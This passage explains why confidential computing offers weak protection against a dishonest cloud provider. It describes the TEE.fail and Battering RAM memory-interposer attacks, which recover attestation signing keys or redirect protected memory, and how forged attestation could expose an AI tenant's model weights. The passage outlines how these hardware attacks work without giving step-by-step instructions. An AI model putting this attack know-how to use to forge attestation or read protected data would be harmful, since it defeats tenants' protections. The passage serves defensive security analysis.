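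Physical attacks are a more serious problem, because a dishonest provider has the server in its own building. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's DDR5 memory and its main board. They built the device for less than $1,000. Intel's and AMD's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text. The researchers recorded this text while the processor used its secret keys, and used the recordings to recover the keys that sign attestation reports.

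With those keys, an attacker can forge a report that passes every check. The researchers showed that this also undermines confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs. C could receive reports that appear to prove its virtual machine and GPU are protected, then send its weights to a machine where the provider can read them. The attack works without touching the GPU's own memory because the GPU's protection depends on a processor that the tenant can no longer verify.

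An attack called Battering RAM, published a few weeks earlier, used a $50 device on older DDR4 memory. The device behaved normally while the server started, then redirected some memory addresses so that the attacker could read or replace data the processor was supposed to protect.

Intel and AMD exclude attacks of this kind from the protection they promise. This matters little to tenants who trust the provider's staff and buildings but worry about other customers or flaws in the hypervisor. But it removes much of the benefit for tenants who chose confidential computing because they don't trust the provider at all. They would need separate assurance about where the server is and who can open it, because an attestation report doesn't cover either.
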